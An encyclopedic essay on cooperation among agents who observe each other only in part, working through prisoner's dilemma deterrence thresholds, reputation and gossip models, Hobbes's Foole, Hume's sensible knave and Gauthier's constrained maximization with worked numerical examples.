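# Cooperation between agents that see each other only in part: translucency, reputation, detection and exclusion

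## What does it mean for agents to observe each other only in part?

Game theory and moral philosophy both study cooperation under partial observation. The agents may be people, firms, states or computer programs. They do better by working together than by acting separately, but they could do better still by cheating, and they cannot see for certain what the others are doing. Philosophers came to the subject by asking whether it is ever rational to keep a promise that one could profitably break, a question Thomas Hobbes gave to a character he called the Foole. Economists came to it through partnerships, cartels and employment, where one side often sees the results of the other's conduct but not the conduct itself.

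Much of the basic theory assumes either that an agent knows nothing about its partner's choice until both have chosen, or that everybody sees every past move without error. Most dealings fall somewhere between these extremes. A buyer, for example, has an impression of the seller, some idea of whether the last delivery was short, and a few reviews by strangers, any of which can mislead.

### The running game

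The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. Historians usually credit it to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked for the Rand Corporation around 1950; the story about two prisoners came from Albert Tucker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), last revised in October 2025, also presents the game as a swap. Suppose two agents each own something that is worth 1 to its owner and 5 to the other. To cooperate is to hand it over, and to defect is to keep it. Call this the running game (the agent's own payoff comes first in each cell):

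| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Agent defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

Block and Levine use the same numbers in *Codes of Conduct, Private Information and Repeated Games* (2015), which deals with agents who can sometimes read each other's intentions.

In a single meeting, the agent does better by defecting whatever its partner does, so it doesn't need to guess the partner's choice. Defecting yields 6 instead of 5 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The same holds for the partner, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 5 each if both cooperated.

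The argument compares 6 with 5, and 1 with 0, while holding the partner's choice fixed. This is legitimate only if the partner cannot react to the agent's choice. *Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2014) calls agents opaque when one agent's change of plan has no effect on what the others do. Agents are translucent when the partner might sense the change and defect as well, so an agent tempted to defect has to weigh the chance of getting 1 against the hope of getting 6. The philosopher David Gauthier calls agents transparent when their intentions are completely visible to others.

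### Meeting again

Opaque agents can still cooperate if they expect further meetings, because each can make its later moves depend on the other's earlier ones. A great deal turns on whether they know when the dealings will end. In a last round that both know to be the last, neither has anything to lose by defecting. Both foresee this, so a threat to defect in the last round carries no weight in the round before it, and the reasoning runs back to the start. Game theorists call it backward induction. (People seldom play this way in long games with a known end, except in the final few rounds.)

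Theorists usually assume that after every round there is a fixed chance, δ, of another, so that agents never know which round will be the last. With δ at 0.9, interactions last ten rounds on average. δ can also represent impatience, as the weight an agent gives to the next round relative to the present one, in which case it is called the discount factor. The mathematics is nearly the same either way. Multiplying the discounted total payoff by (1−δ) converts it to a convenient per-round value, so a payoff of 5 in every round forever is worth 5.

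Grim trigger is the bluntest way to use the future as a threat. An agent following it cooperates until it first observes a defection, then defects forever. John Nash described it in the early 1950s, in comments on a draft of Flood's report. If both agents follow it and see every move, each gets 5 per round. An agent that defects gets 6 once and 1 in every later round, a discounted average of 6(1−δ) + δ, or 6 − 5δ, per round. Cooperating is at least as good when 5 ≥ 6 − 5δ, which means δ must be at least 0.2. Grim trigger on both sides is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent gains by departing from it alone. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) gives the general condition. If the payoffs are rescaled so that a lone defector gets 1 and mutual defection gives 0, the reward for mutual cooperation plus δ must be at least 1. In the running game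 the rescaled reward is 0.8, so δ must again be at least 0.2.

Theorists favour grim trigger because it makes the strongest possible threat. Axelrod explains in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory* (2000) that if grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation in the repeated dilemma, no other conditional strategy can, but he does not recommend playing it. It came 7th of 14 entries in his first computer tournament and 52nd of 62 in his second. Other programs occasionally defected to see what would happen, and could not know beforehand that the retaliation would never stop.

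### Disposition, action and record

"Observing a partner" can mean several things, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

An agent's disposition is how it is set to behave, as distinct from what it does on one occasion. A partner may be able to see part of it before play begins. Capraro and Halpern mention widened pupils and the "tells" of poker players. A firm or state that has to deliberate in public reveals more. This information can change a partner's first move, so it matters even to agents who will never meet again.

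An agent can see another's action only after it is taken, and seeing it helps only if something can still depend on it. Signals about past actions are called monitoring. Monitoring is public if all agents see the same signal and private if each sees its own, in which case two agents may disagree about whether anything went wrong. If the payoffs in the running game's table are exact, a cooperator who receives 0 knows that it has met a defector. Models of noisy monitoring treat those figures as averages, so a single payoff can leave an agent in doubt. In the repeated games that Block and Levine study, what an agent earns in a round depends on the signal it receives, and the partner's action only changes the odds of each signal. For example, fruit may have spoiled because the seller was careless or because the week was hot.

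A record is stored information about what an agent did to others, and it allows strangers to punish that agent. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), on gossip among self-interested AI language models, includes a proof for a population in which agents take turns giving and receiving help. Everyone sees every refusal, and after a single refusal all of them stop helping for good. Helping is then worthwhile as long as the discount factor is at least the cost of help divided by its benefit. In the running game, the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 5, so the threshold is again 0.2, even though the agents who punish may never have lost anything to the cheat. The result depends entirely on everyone seeing every refusal, because where news spreads poorly, a cheat can move on to agents who haven't heard about the refusal.

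An agent's disposition, actions and record may not match. An agent disposed to cooperate can defect by mistake, and one disposed to cheat may have a spotless record because cheating has not yet been worthwhile.

### Misses and false alarms

Any of these observations can be wrong in two ways. The detection probability, d, is the chance that others recognise a defection (or a disposition to defect), so they miss it with probability 1−d. The false alarm rate, f, is the chance that others take an honest agent for a cheat. An observer who demands stronger evidence before acting will raise fewer false alarms but miss more cheats.

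*Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) treats partial observation as a problem of statistical testing, in which a false punishment is a Type I error and a missed deviation is a Type II error. It gives the example of auditors, who compare a company's accounts with what they would expect from past trends and investigate when the gap grows too wide. Anti-doping agencies do something similar with an athlete's blood values over several years, and neither they nor the auditors see the misconduct itself. In the paper's model, the agents agree to vary their moves at random in set proportions, and each sees only the moves that come up, so only a run of odd moves counts as evidence.

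The first of their two tests keeps the chance of ever punishing an honest agent below a chosen level, however long the game lasts, but it deters only cheats who deviate in the same way every round. The second examines play in blocks and deters any pattern of deviation, but it lacks the first test's long-run protection for honest agents.

Under grim trigger, a false alarm does much more harm than a miss, because it puts two honest agents into permanent defection and each then loses 4 per round. A miss gives the victim one bad round and makes cheating a little more attractive. If every round carries a 1% risk of a false alarm, an honest pair has only about a 37% chance of still cooperating after a hundred rounds.

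When there are more than two agents, they also need to know whom to punish. Berwanger and Ramanujam (2017), in *Deviator Detection under Imperfect Monitoring*, point out that grim trigger presupposes common knowledge of who deviated, meaning that the others must know who it was, know that the rest know, and so on. They study how to construct strategies that identify the deviator. No algorithm can decide in every case whether such a strategy exists if the players cannot follow the overall state of the game, but an algorithm can if they can follow the state and only their view of the actions is imperfect.

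### When a single defection does not pay

Set false alarms aside, so that f is zero, and suppose that once a partner recognises a defection both agents know it and both defect from then on. An agent considers cheating once and then going back to cooperation if nobody notices. It gets 6 now. Afterwards it expects 1 per round with probability d and 5 per round with probability 1−d. The plan is worth

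6(1−δ) + δ[d × 1 + (1−d) × 5],

and honest play is worth 5. Rearranging shows when cheating does not pay:

(1−δ) × (gain from cheating) ≤ δ × d × (value per round inside − value per round after punishment).

In the running game the gain is 1 and the two values are 5 and 1, so the condition becomes (1−δ) ≤ 4δd, or δ ≥ 1/(1+4d). An agent that defects unnoticed is in the same position as before, so if a single defection is not worthwhile, a planned series of them is not either.

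| Detection probability d | Lowest δ that deters | Average length of dealings at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every defection) | 0.20 | 1.25 rounds |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.5 rounds |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 2.25 rounds |
| 0.05 (one in twenty) | 0.83 | 6 rounds |
| 0.01 (one in a hundred) | 0.96 | 26 rounds |

Even quite poor detection can deter cheating. If dealings last six rounds on average, a partner who notices one defection in twenty can be enough, because the cheat gains 1 once but risks losing 4 in every remaining round.

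Deterrence can fail because any one of the terms to the right of the inequality is too small. If d is zero, defection is never punished, so no amount of patience will deter it. If δ is below 0.2, even perfect detection does not deter, because the agent cares too little about later rounds. The punishment may also be too mild. If a cheat can earn 4 per round elsewhere once its partner has broken off, it loses 1 per round instead of 4, and with one defection in twenty detected, the lowest δ that deters rises from 0.83 to 0.95. Because d and the loss multiply each other, a harsher punishment could in principle make up for weak detection. The running game does not allow this, because an agent can always secure 1 per round by defecting, so no partner can make it lose more than 4.

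The condition is mild partly because it leaves out false alarms. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, prove a limit that holds for every equilibrium, under public or private monitoring, when no signal amounts to proof:

gain from deviating ≤ √[ δ/(1−δ) × detectability × payoff variance ].

Detectability measures how far the signals after a deviation differ from those after honest play, giving more weight to signals that honest play rarely produces. If an alarm goes off after half of all defections and one in twenty honest moves, detectability is about 4.3. If it goes off after one in four honest moves instead, detectability falls to about 0.33. With no false alarms, detectability is infinite, and a single alarm proves defection. The variance term implies that honest agents will sometimes suffer for bad luck, because noisy signals deter defection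 only if future payoffs rise and fall with them.

### Many equilibria

Grim trigger supports constant cooperation, but repetition supports much else besides. The general result is known as the folk theorem. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a classic version in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (1986), which Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games*, states precisely. Take any set of average payoffs that the agents could produce by some pattern of play and that gives each of them more than it can guarantee itself. Then, for δ close enough to 1, some equilibrium yields those payoffs. (With more than two agents, their interests must also differ enough for the others to punish one of them without punishing themselves.)

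In the running game, an agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 per round. Sufficiently patient agents can therefore sustain constant cooperation in equilibrium. They can also sustain a pattern in which one agent always cooperates while the other cooperates only every fourth round. The exploited agent then averages 1.25 and the exploiter 5.75, but the exploited agent has no reason to deviate, since that would lead to a payoff of 1 per round. Constant defection is also an equilibrium, at any δ, because cooperating with a partner who always defects lowers an agent's payoff by 1 each time and doesn't change what the partner does.

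Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin showed in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (1994) that the result also holds with noisy public signals if they are informative enough. Their main requirement is that the agents have some way of playing in which a deviation by one agent never changes the odds of the signals in the same way as a deviation by another. A team that sees only its total output may not meet this requirement, because the total is the same whoever is idle.

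The theorem does not determine which equilibrium the agents will reach. According to the 2024 lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare, analysts usually map out the large set of equilibria and sometimes tacitly assume that the players settle on a cooperative one. *Folk Theorems, Second Version* adds that the equilibria theorists construct often require agents to know exactly how likely each signal is after each action, which is rarely realistic. In the running game, if an agent believes its partner's detection rate is one in a hundred when it is actually one in twenty, it will think that deterrence requires a δ of 0.96 when 0.83 is enough.

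## Why not cheat only when nobody is likely to notice?

The deterrence condition uses one detection probability for every round. In practice, cheating is much safer on some occasions than on others. An agent that can tell them apart may keep its agreements when a breach would probably be detected and break them otherwise. Thomas Hobbes discussed this problem in chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651).

### The Foole and the sensible knave

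Hobbes's third law of nature requires people to perform their covenants, which are agreements that leave at least one party with something still to do. His imaginary opponent, the Foole, claims that "there is no such thing as Justice" and that a person may keep or break a covenant, whichever benefits him more. Hobbes does not count promises as covenants when neither side has any assurance that the other will act, so he sets them aside. He and the Foole disagree about someone whose partner has already performed or will have to. That person has nothing to fear from the partner and would only lose by performing.

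A partner who expects to be cheated will not go first. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the one whose corn ripens later expects no help in return. Neither helps, and both lose their crops.

Hobbes replies that people who unite for peace and defence will admit or keep a known covenant-breaker only by mistake. The covenant-breaker may benefit from such a mistake, but he "cannot reasonably reckon upon" it "as the means of his security". As Darwall explains in *Hobbes IV* (2008), Hobbes's point is that a good result does not make an action reasonable if the agent could not have counted on it.

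In the same passage, Hobbes writes as if the covenant-breaker also declares that he thinks it reasonable to break covenants. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* objects that breaking a rule is not the same as publicly announcing the breach. Robson (2015), in *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes’s Claim Against the “Fool”*, distinguishes the overt Fool, who advertises his policy and soon has no partners, from the covert Fool, who is much harder to answer. He also quotes the philosopher Gregory Kavka's objection that breaking the covenant accords with right reason if discovery is improbable enough and the gain is large enough.

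Hume's sensible knave, from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is a careful version of the covert Foole. He agrees that honesty is a good general rule and usually follows it, but he cheats when it looks safe. Browne's *Morality and rationality* treats him and the Foole together, since both ask why a rational person should follow moral rules that bring no immediate benefit. The knave can accept everything Hobbes says about known cheats, because he doesn't intend to be caught.

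### How safe is safe enough?

Solving the deterrence condition for d gives the knave a rule. Cheating pays on any occasion where

d < (1−δ) × gain from cheating ÷ (δ × loss per round after detection).

In the running game with δ at 0.9, this comes to 0.1 ÷ (0.9 × 4), or about 2.8%. The agent expects nine more rounds after the present one, and if detected it loses 4 in each, or 36 altogether. Cheating gains it 1, so cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below 1 in 36, which is the same figure.

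| δ | Expected further rounds | Total loss if detected | Cheating for a gain of 1 pays below | Cheating for a gain of 10 pays below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 25% | always pays |
| 0.8 | 4 | 16 | 6.3% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 36 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 0.99 | 99 | 396 | 0.25% | 2.5% |

An agent near the end of its dealings can take large risks. Robson gives the example of a person with three months to live who can cheat on a contract and needs to hide it only for those three months. An agent can also take large risks when the gain is unusually large.

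Hobbes had much larger losses in mind, since he thought that a person without confederates would die. If the loss from detection were a hundred times as large as in the running game, the threshold at δ = 0.9 would fall to about 0.03%, and few occasions are that safe. The threshold is higher where exclusion is a mild punishment.

A successful knave also has slightly more to lose than an honest agent. If one round in ten offers a completely safe breach, taking it raises the knave's average payoff from 5 to 5.1. The extra 0.1 lowers the threshold for other, riskier breaches from 2.8% to 2.7%.

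### Why cheats who get caught may still profit

An agent that keeps cheating is likely to be caught eventually, even if each breach will probably go unnoticed. If its partner has a 5% chance of noticing each breach, the partner will notice at least one of twenty with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With the same 5% chance and δ at 0.9, an agent that defects in every round of the running game averages 4.45 per round, compared with 5 for honest play.

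This argument works against a habitual cheat who treats each small risk as zero, but not against the knave. He would have declined even the first breach at a 5% chance of detection, because that is above the threshold. At lower risks, the gains from repeated cheating accumulate along with the chance of being noticed. If the chance is 2% per breach, the partner has about a 33% chance of noticing at least one of twenty breaches, yet an agent that defects in every round averages 5.24. A knave who waits for occasions with a 0.1% chance of detection can commit twenty breaches at a total risk of about 2%.

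### What the community has to know

In *The Invisible Foole*, Vanderschraaf (2009) reads Hobbes's reply to the Foole as an early folk theorem. The members of a community meet different partners over time, and each follows what he calls the Humean strategy, performing with innocent partners and not with guilty ones. An agent becomes guilty by committing what Kavka calls an offensive violation, which is breaking a covenant that the other side is keeping. Hobbes permits a defensive violation, which is refusing to perform when one expects the other side to cheat. If everyone else follows the Humean strategy and dealings are likely to continue for long enough, the Foole does best by performing too.

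Nothing guarantees that everyone else will follow it. If the others keep their covenants regardless of what happens, the Foole can exploit them indefinitely. If most of them cheat, he might as well take advantage of the few who don't. Hobbes needs to show that reason requires keeping covenants, but a folk theorem shows only that keeping them is one equilibrium among many.

The reply also depends on common knowledge. Kavka and the philosopher Brian Skyrms pointed out that cooperation can unravel if it is common knowledge that nobody will live to see a millionth covenant, because the backward induction then starts from a round that nobody expects to reach. Vanderschraaf adds that too little common knowledge is just as damaging, since members who cannot reliably tell the innocent from the guilty cannot follow the Humean strategy. His example of an institution that solves this problem is the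 credit bureau, provided that most of the reports it receives are accurate.

In the earlier paper *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf (2007) let agents refuse to deal with a partner. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, an onlooker who sees an agent defect may not know whether it is cheating or punishing a cheat. If agents instead punish by refusing to deal, defection inside a covenant is always an offence.

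One of the paper's theorems allows for imperfect detection. Each offence becomes public with a fixed probability, and if it does, the whole community boycotts the offender. Otherwise everyone, including the victim, carries on as before. With the payoffs of the running game, a partner in every round and δ at 0.9, the theorem gives the same threshold of 2.8%. The victim knows who cheated him, but if he alone boycotted the cheat, the others might take him for the offender. So the relevant d is the chance that the community finds out, which may be far lower than the chance that the victim does.

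Vanderschraaf then replaced the public announcements with gossip. His computer simulations extend a program by Gaylord and D'Andria in which agents wander over a grid of 2,500 cells, 70% of them occupied, and deal with those they meet. If both perform, each gains 1. If only one double-crosses, it gains 2 and its victim loses 2. If both double-cross, each loses 1, and refusing to deal yields 0. Half the agents are Fooles and half are Humeans, who perform unless the partner is on their blacklist and who exchange blacklists with the partners they deal with.

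In the original program the Fooles double-crossed everyone they could and never lied about others. Word of them spread quickly, and the Humeans earned far more over 500 rounds. Vanderschraaf's Fooles double-crossed only a third of the time and added their victims' names to the blacklists they passed on, and they earned more than the Humeans. Their slander raised the false alarm rate. It also protected them from detection, because Humeans who shunned a victim never saw that victim's blacklist.

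In runs of 1,000 rounds, Fooles who double-crossed three-quarters of the time had lost their advantage by about round 600. Humeans also overtook the more moderate Fooles when Humeans made up three-quarters of the population. When the Fooles made up three-quarters instead, the Humeans' average earnings were negative and kept falling. These are single runs with fixed strategies, and the Fooles choose at random when to double-cross. The runs are evidence that moderation and slander can be advantageous where news travels only by gossip, but they do not test a knave who decides when to cheat based on the risk.

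### A cheat nobody can identify

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, and argues that a person with such a ring would have no reason to be just. Vanderschraaf gives the Foole this ring and the power to look like someone else. This Invisible Foole can make a covenant in another person's name and vanish when it is his turn to perform, and the community will punish the person he impersonated. A thief using a stolen credit card number is in a similar position.

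One possible answer is that the ring may fail. Suppose the community forgives ordinary offenders once they have made amends but never forgives a known user of the ring. Using the ring is then unprofitable if the chance per round of exposing past users is high enough and agents care enough about the future. In the running game with δ at 0.9, a chance of only 0.3% per round is enough to deter a single hidden breach, because the risk continues in every later round. It does not deter a Foole who intends to keep using the ring, because his punishment will be the same whether he has used it once or fifty times, so later breaches add nothing to his risk. Constant use becomes unprofitable only when the chance of exposure reaches 2.8% per round.

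If the ring never fails, the community can punish the Foole only by punishing everyone. In another of Vanderschraaf's models, each victim of a breach may lose patience and stop performing for anybody. Those they let down may do the same, until the Foole too has nobody left to exploit. The threat works even when nobody knows who cheated, but honest members suffer along with the Foole, and an accidental breach could start the same collapse.

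The proofs for both models are in an unpublished manuscript. Vanderschraaf himself considers the answers inconclusive, because the Foole has no reason to assume in advance that he lives among people so ready to punish.

### Opportunists open the way

Each of these arguments concerns one cheat among people who otherwise keep their agreements. Albert and Rusch (2013), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Golden Opportunities for Defection, and Inclusive Reputation*, ask what happens when successful cheats have imitators or offspring. The economist Robert Frank used the term "golden opportunity" for a chance to cheat when detection is unusually unlikely. Albert and Rusch widen it to any occasion on which an agent in good standing raises its expected lifetime payoff by defecting, even though everyone else cooperates with those in good standing. This includes occasions when the gain is unusually large, which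 are the ones they simulate.

In the simplest of these simulations, each agent plays two prisoner's dilemmas with different partners and leaves offspring in proportion to its earnings. In about a third of the games, every payoff is four times as large. Conditional cooperators cooperate with partners in good standing, and an agent that defects against such a partner loses its own good standing. Agents that always defect cannot displace the conditional cooperators, because they gain less by defecting in the first game than they lose in the second.

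The outcome changes when Albert and Rusch add opportunists, which behave like conditional cooperators in ordinary games and defect in rich games. The opportunists drive out the conditional cooperators, and agents that always defect then drive out the opportunists. With the running game's payoffs and one rich game in ten, opportunists start to gain on conditional cooperators once a rich game is worth more than 2.4 times an ordinary one.

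A longer version has ten games per lifetime and a continuous range of stakes. Each opportunist defects when the stakes exceed its threshold. Those with slightly lower thresholds defect a little sooner and earn more, so thresholds fall from generation to generation until nearly everyone defects nearly all the time. The knave's success attracts others who make exceptions a little more freely than he does, even if he is right that one more exception will not endanger the general rule.

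Albert and Rusch propose a remedy called inclusive reputation, in which a newcomer starts with the standing of its parent, or of whoever it learned its behaviour from, instead of a clean record. An opportunist's descendants then cannot repeat its success, and conditional cooperators prevail in simulations with otherwise identical settings. However, a mistaken report about an innocent agent also ruins the reputation of its descendants. Albert and Rusch acknowledge that their exact results depend on the numbers they chose, and that most of the evidence for inherited reputation in real communities is anecdotal.

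Inclusive reputation works against agents that cheat openly when the stakes are high, but it is much less effective against agents that cheat unseen, because a parent whose cheating nobody has noticed still passes on a good reputation to its offspring.

### Guilt, carelessness and misjudged risk

Cheating may also hurt the cheat even if nobody notices. Robson argues that a person's first serious breach brings intense guilt, and that each later one adds a smaller amount. He cites an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2011), who concluded that people sometimes cooperate against their own interest because they expect to feel guilty if they don't. In the running game, guilt greater than 1 would outweigh the gain from even a perfectly safe breach. When the gain is 10, the guilt would have to be greater than 10.

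The argument therefore depends on an empirical claim about how much guilt people feel relative to what they stand to gain. Robson concedes that this varies a great deal, and that someone who already carries guilt from other parts of life may feel little more after first breaking a covenant.

People who grow numb to guilt are supposed to face a different danger, because they break more covenants and so someone is more likely to notice. This argument also requires their risk to grow faster than their skill at concealment, and Robson allows that practice may make some cheats harder to catch. More breaches alone don't make cheating unprofitable, as the 2% example showed. For that, numbness has to make the cheat less selective, so that he starts accepting risks of 5% where he once insisted on 1%.

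Robson also argues that people who find cheating easy will conclude that others find it easy too, and will come to suspect their friends and business partners. The more often they cheat successfully, the more suspicious they become. This deters people only if they judge others by themselves and find constant suspicion hard to live with. Where cheating is common, however, the suspicion would also help protect them from being cheated.

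Misjudged risk is a more serious problem for the knave, because he relies on judging when cheating is safe. Darwall describes how Kavka used this problem to interpret Hobbes. When the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, a person may do better to adopt a rule of keeping covenants, except where that would endanger his life, than to judge each case on its merits. Darwall compares judging case by case to playing Russian roulette for prizes, using a gun with many chambers.

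The running game shows roughly how accurate the knave has to be. Suppose δ is 0.9 and he cheats only when he believes he is completely safe. If he is wrong on one such occasion in eighteen, and the chance of detection on that occasion is one half, his average risk is 2.8% and his whole advantage is gone. He would be slow to learn this from experience. The probability that twenty breaches in a row go undetected is 67% if the true risk is 2% each time and 36% if it is 5%, so a long record of success is weak evidence of which side of the threshold he is on.

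The argument from misjudged risk works only if people underestimate their chances of being noticed and cannot make up for this by leaving a wide margin of safety. That may be true of most people on most occasions, but it is not true of everyone, and an agent that can reliably recognise the safe occasions loses by following Kavka's rule. David Gauthier thought that Hobbes needed a different kind of argument. As Zenzinger explains in *The Resurgence of the Foole*, Gauthier thought Hobbes should have said that keeping a covenant can be rational even when it does not directly benefit the agent, provided that the agent benefits from being disposed to keep it.

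## How well must agents read each other for cooperation to pay in a single meeting?

Gauthier's argument in chapter VI of *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is meant to hold even when two agents play the running game once and never meet again. Neither agent can punish a defection in a later round, so the deterrence condition cannot help. An agent can respond only to what it reads in its partner beforehand.

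### Constrained and straightforward maximizers

Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always takes the action that is best for itself given what it expects the others to do, so it defects in a single play of the running game. A constrained maximizer is willing to do its part in a plan that benefits everyone, provided it expects enough of the others to do theirs. Gauthier also requires the outcome to be nearly fair and nearly free of waste. In the running game, the obvious plan is for both agents to cooperate. Mintoff (1993), in *Rational Intention, Rational Action*, simplifies the definition for such cases, so that a constrained maximizer cooperates if and only if it expects to get more by doing so than it would get if nobody cooperated.

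If the partner will cooperate with probability q, cooperating earns 5q on average. Mutual defection earns 1, so a constrained maximizer cooperates when q is above 0.2, even though defecting would earn it exactly 1 more whatever the partner does. Hume's sensible knave also keeps most of his agreements, but he would take that extra 1 if he thought it safe. A constrained maximizer would not take it even then, although it does defect against partners it expects to defect.

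Suppose first that dispositions are transparent and that a share s of the population is constrained. Everyone recognizes a straightforward maximizer and defects against it, so it gets 1. A constrained maximizer gets 5 when it meets another constrained maximizer and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 4s. That average is 3 if half the population is constrained and 1.4 if a tenth is. Constrained maximizers therefore do better on average than straightforward ones as long as they have others to cooperate with.

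### The threshold for translucent agents

Gauthier did not think that people are transparent. He called them translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions fairly well but not with certainty. Two probabilities then matter. Let m be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let e be the chance that a constrained maximizer takes a straightforward one for a fellow cooperator, so that the straightforward maximizer exploits it. (Gauthier writes p, q and r for m, e and s.)

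Every agent can count on 1, the payoff from mutual defection, and gains or loses relative to that. A constrained maximizer gains 4 when it meets another and they recognise each other, and loses 1 when a straightforward maximizer exploits it. A straightforward maximizer gains 5 when it exploits someone. Their expected payoffs are

constrained: 1 + 4sm − (1−s)e

straightforward: 1 + 5se.

Being constrained pays better when 4sm is greater than 5se + (1−s)e. Dividing both sides by 4se gives the threshold:

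m/e > 5/4 + (1−s)/(4s), or more simply m/e > 1 + 1/(4s).

Gauthier's own example uses payoffs of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Each member of a constrained pair gains only 1/3 by cooperating, while an exploiter gains 2/3, so the threshold rises to 1 + 1/s.

| Share of constrained agents (s) | m/e needed in the running game | m/e needed with Gauthier's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.25 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 1.5 | 3 |
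| 1/4 | 2 | 5 |
| 1/10 | 3.5 | 11 |
| 1/100 | 26 | 101 |

The required ratio is always above 1, meaning that two constrained agents who meet must be more likely to cooperate than either would be to fall for a cheat. Constrained agents who cannot tell each other from cheats never reach this ratio, because they are no more likely to cooperate with each other than to fall for a cheat. As constrained agents become rarer, they meet more cheats for every cooperative partner, so they have to be better at telling the two apart.

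In an earlier essay, Gauthier argued that constrained maximizers must do better because they have some chance of making and keeping agreements, while straightforward maximizers have none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) points out that the chance of successful cooperation must also be large enough to make up for being exploited from time to time.

The threshold also doesn't measure how much an agent gains by meeting it. If m is 0.8 and e is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and with half the population constrained, constrained agents earn 2.5 and the others earn 1.5. A very suspicious agent might have an m of 0.02 and an e of 0.005. Its ratio is also 4, but its advantage is only 0.025 instead of 1, because it rarely cooperates.

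### Accidental exploitation

Gauthier's formula leaves out the case in which one constrained maximizer recognises another and cooperates, but the other misjudges it and defects. The second agent then exploits the first unintentionally. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds these mistakes to the model and examines which values the recognition rates can take.

The running game shows what difference the accidents make. Suppose each constrained agent recognises a straightforward maximizer with probability d and mistakes a constrained one for a cheat with probability f. Two constrained agents then average 5 − 4f each, and being constrained pays better when

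(1−f)/(1−d) > 1 + 1/(4s).

With d at 0.8 and f at 0.2, the left side is 4. Counting only the meetings in which both agents judge correctly would give 0.64 ÷ 0.2, or 3.2. Meetings in which only one agent judges correctly therefore help constrained agents on average, because the one who defects by mistake gains 5, the other loses only 1, and each agent is equally likely to be on either side. Those meetings would hurt constrained agents on average if a lone cooperator lost 10.

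### Why would anyone be the first?

The derivation takes s as given, which Mintoff argues Gauthier is not entitled to do. Gauthier's agents must allow for each other's choices when deciding whether to cooperate, but they treat each other's dispositions as fixed when choosing their own. Franssen concludes that the argument applies only to a single rational agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational agents meet, he argues, both will choose to be constrained only under very demanding assumptions.

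Part of the difficulty shows up when two agents choose their dispositions independently before a single running game. With m at 0.8 and e at 0.2, the agent's own expected payoffs are:

| | Partner constrained | Partner straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent constrained | 4.2 | 0.8 |
| Agent straightforward | 2 | 1 |

If each agent expects the other to be constrained, neither gains by being anything else. But mutual straightforwardness is also an equilibrium, because an agent that becomes constrained when the other is straightforward loses 0.2. In a larger population with the same recognition rates, being constrained does better than being straightforward once constrained agents make up more than a twelfth of the population, or more than a third with Gauthier's payoffs. Good recognition can therefore sustain constraint once it is common enough, but doesn't give any agent a reason to adopt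 it first.

Gauthier calls the choice among dispositions a "heuristic device", meaning that nobody has to have made such a choice. He asks whether the disposition serves the person who has it. Mintoff replies that the difficulty remains, since one cannot say whether a disposition serves its owner without assuming something about everyone else's. The argument works better as an explanation of how constrained agents can prosper where they are already established. That is useful, but it falls short of Gauthier's aim of showing that any rational agent has reason to become constrained.

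### Two agents waiting for each other

Even perfect recognition does not guarantee cooperation. Mintoff considers two transparent constrained maximizers, each of which knows that the other will cooperate if and only if it expects cooperation in return. Both will cooperate if both expect cooperation and defect if neither does, and their dispositions do not determine which will happen.

The obvious repair is to say that a constrained maximizer cooperates with anyone it believes to be a constrained maximizer. That makes the definition circular, because the agent has to know what a constrained maximizer is before it can look for one. The philosopher Richmond Campbell suggested looking for a different property that straightforward maximizers lack. One of his candidates is readiness to return cooperation when moving second. A second mover already knows what its partner did, so it isn't waiting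 for anything. A straightforward maximizer in that position would take 6 instead of 5. Two agents that each recognise this readiness in the other can therefore both cooperate, and neither has to guess first what the other expects. (Peter Danielson, who wrote such agents as computer programs, had to deal with the same problem.)

When agents are only translucent, they also need to know how well they can read each other. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* argues that each agent's ability to detect dispositions must be common knowledge, which is far more than Gauthier asks for. Suppose Ann correctly sees that Bob is constrained but thinks he has only a 15% chance of seeing the same in her. She expects 5 × 0.15, or 0.75, from cooperating. That is less than 1, so she defects, even if Bob is an excellent judge of character. If Bob suspects that she thinks this way, he will defect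 too.

In the same paper, ordinary maximizers can also cooperate through repeated play. Gauthier had objected that cooperation based on outside enforcement wastes resources, but according to the paper, a threat to stop cooperating wastes nothing unless someone has to carry it out. This is true when agents can see each other's actions clearly, but false alarms sometimes lead them to carry out the threat against honest partners, which is wasteful. Repetition also doesn't help agents who meet only once.

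### Looking constrained without being so

Gauthier compares only two dispositions. Mintoff notes that his argument can't show that an agent ought to be constrained if some third disposition would serve the agent better. An obvious candidate is the disposition to look like a constrained maximizer and defect anyway.

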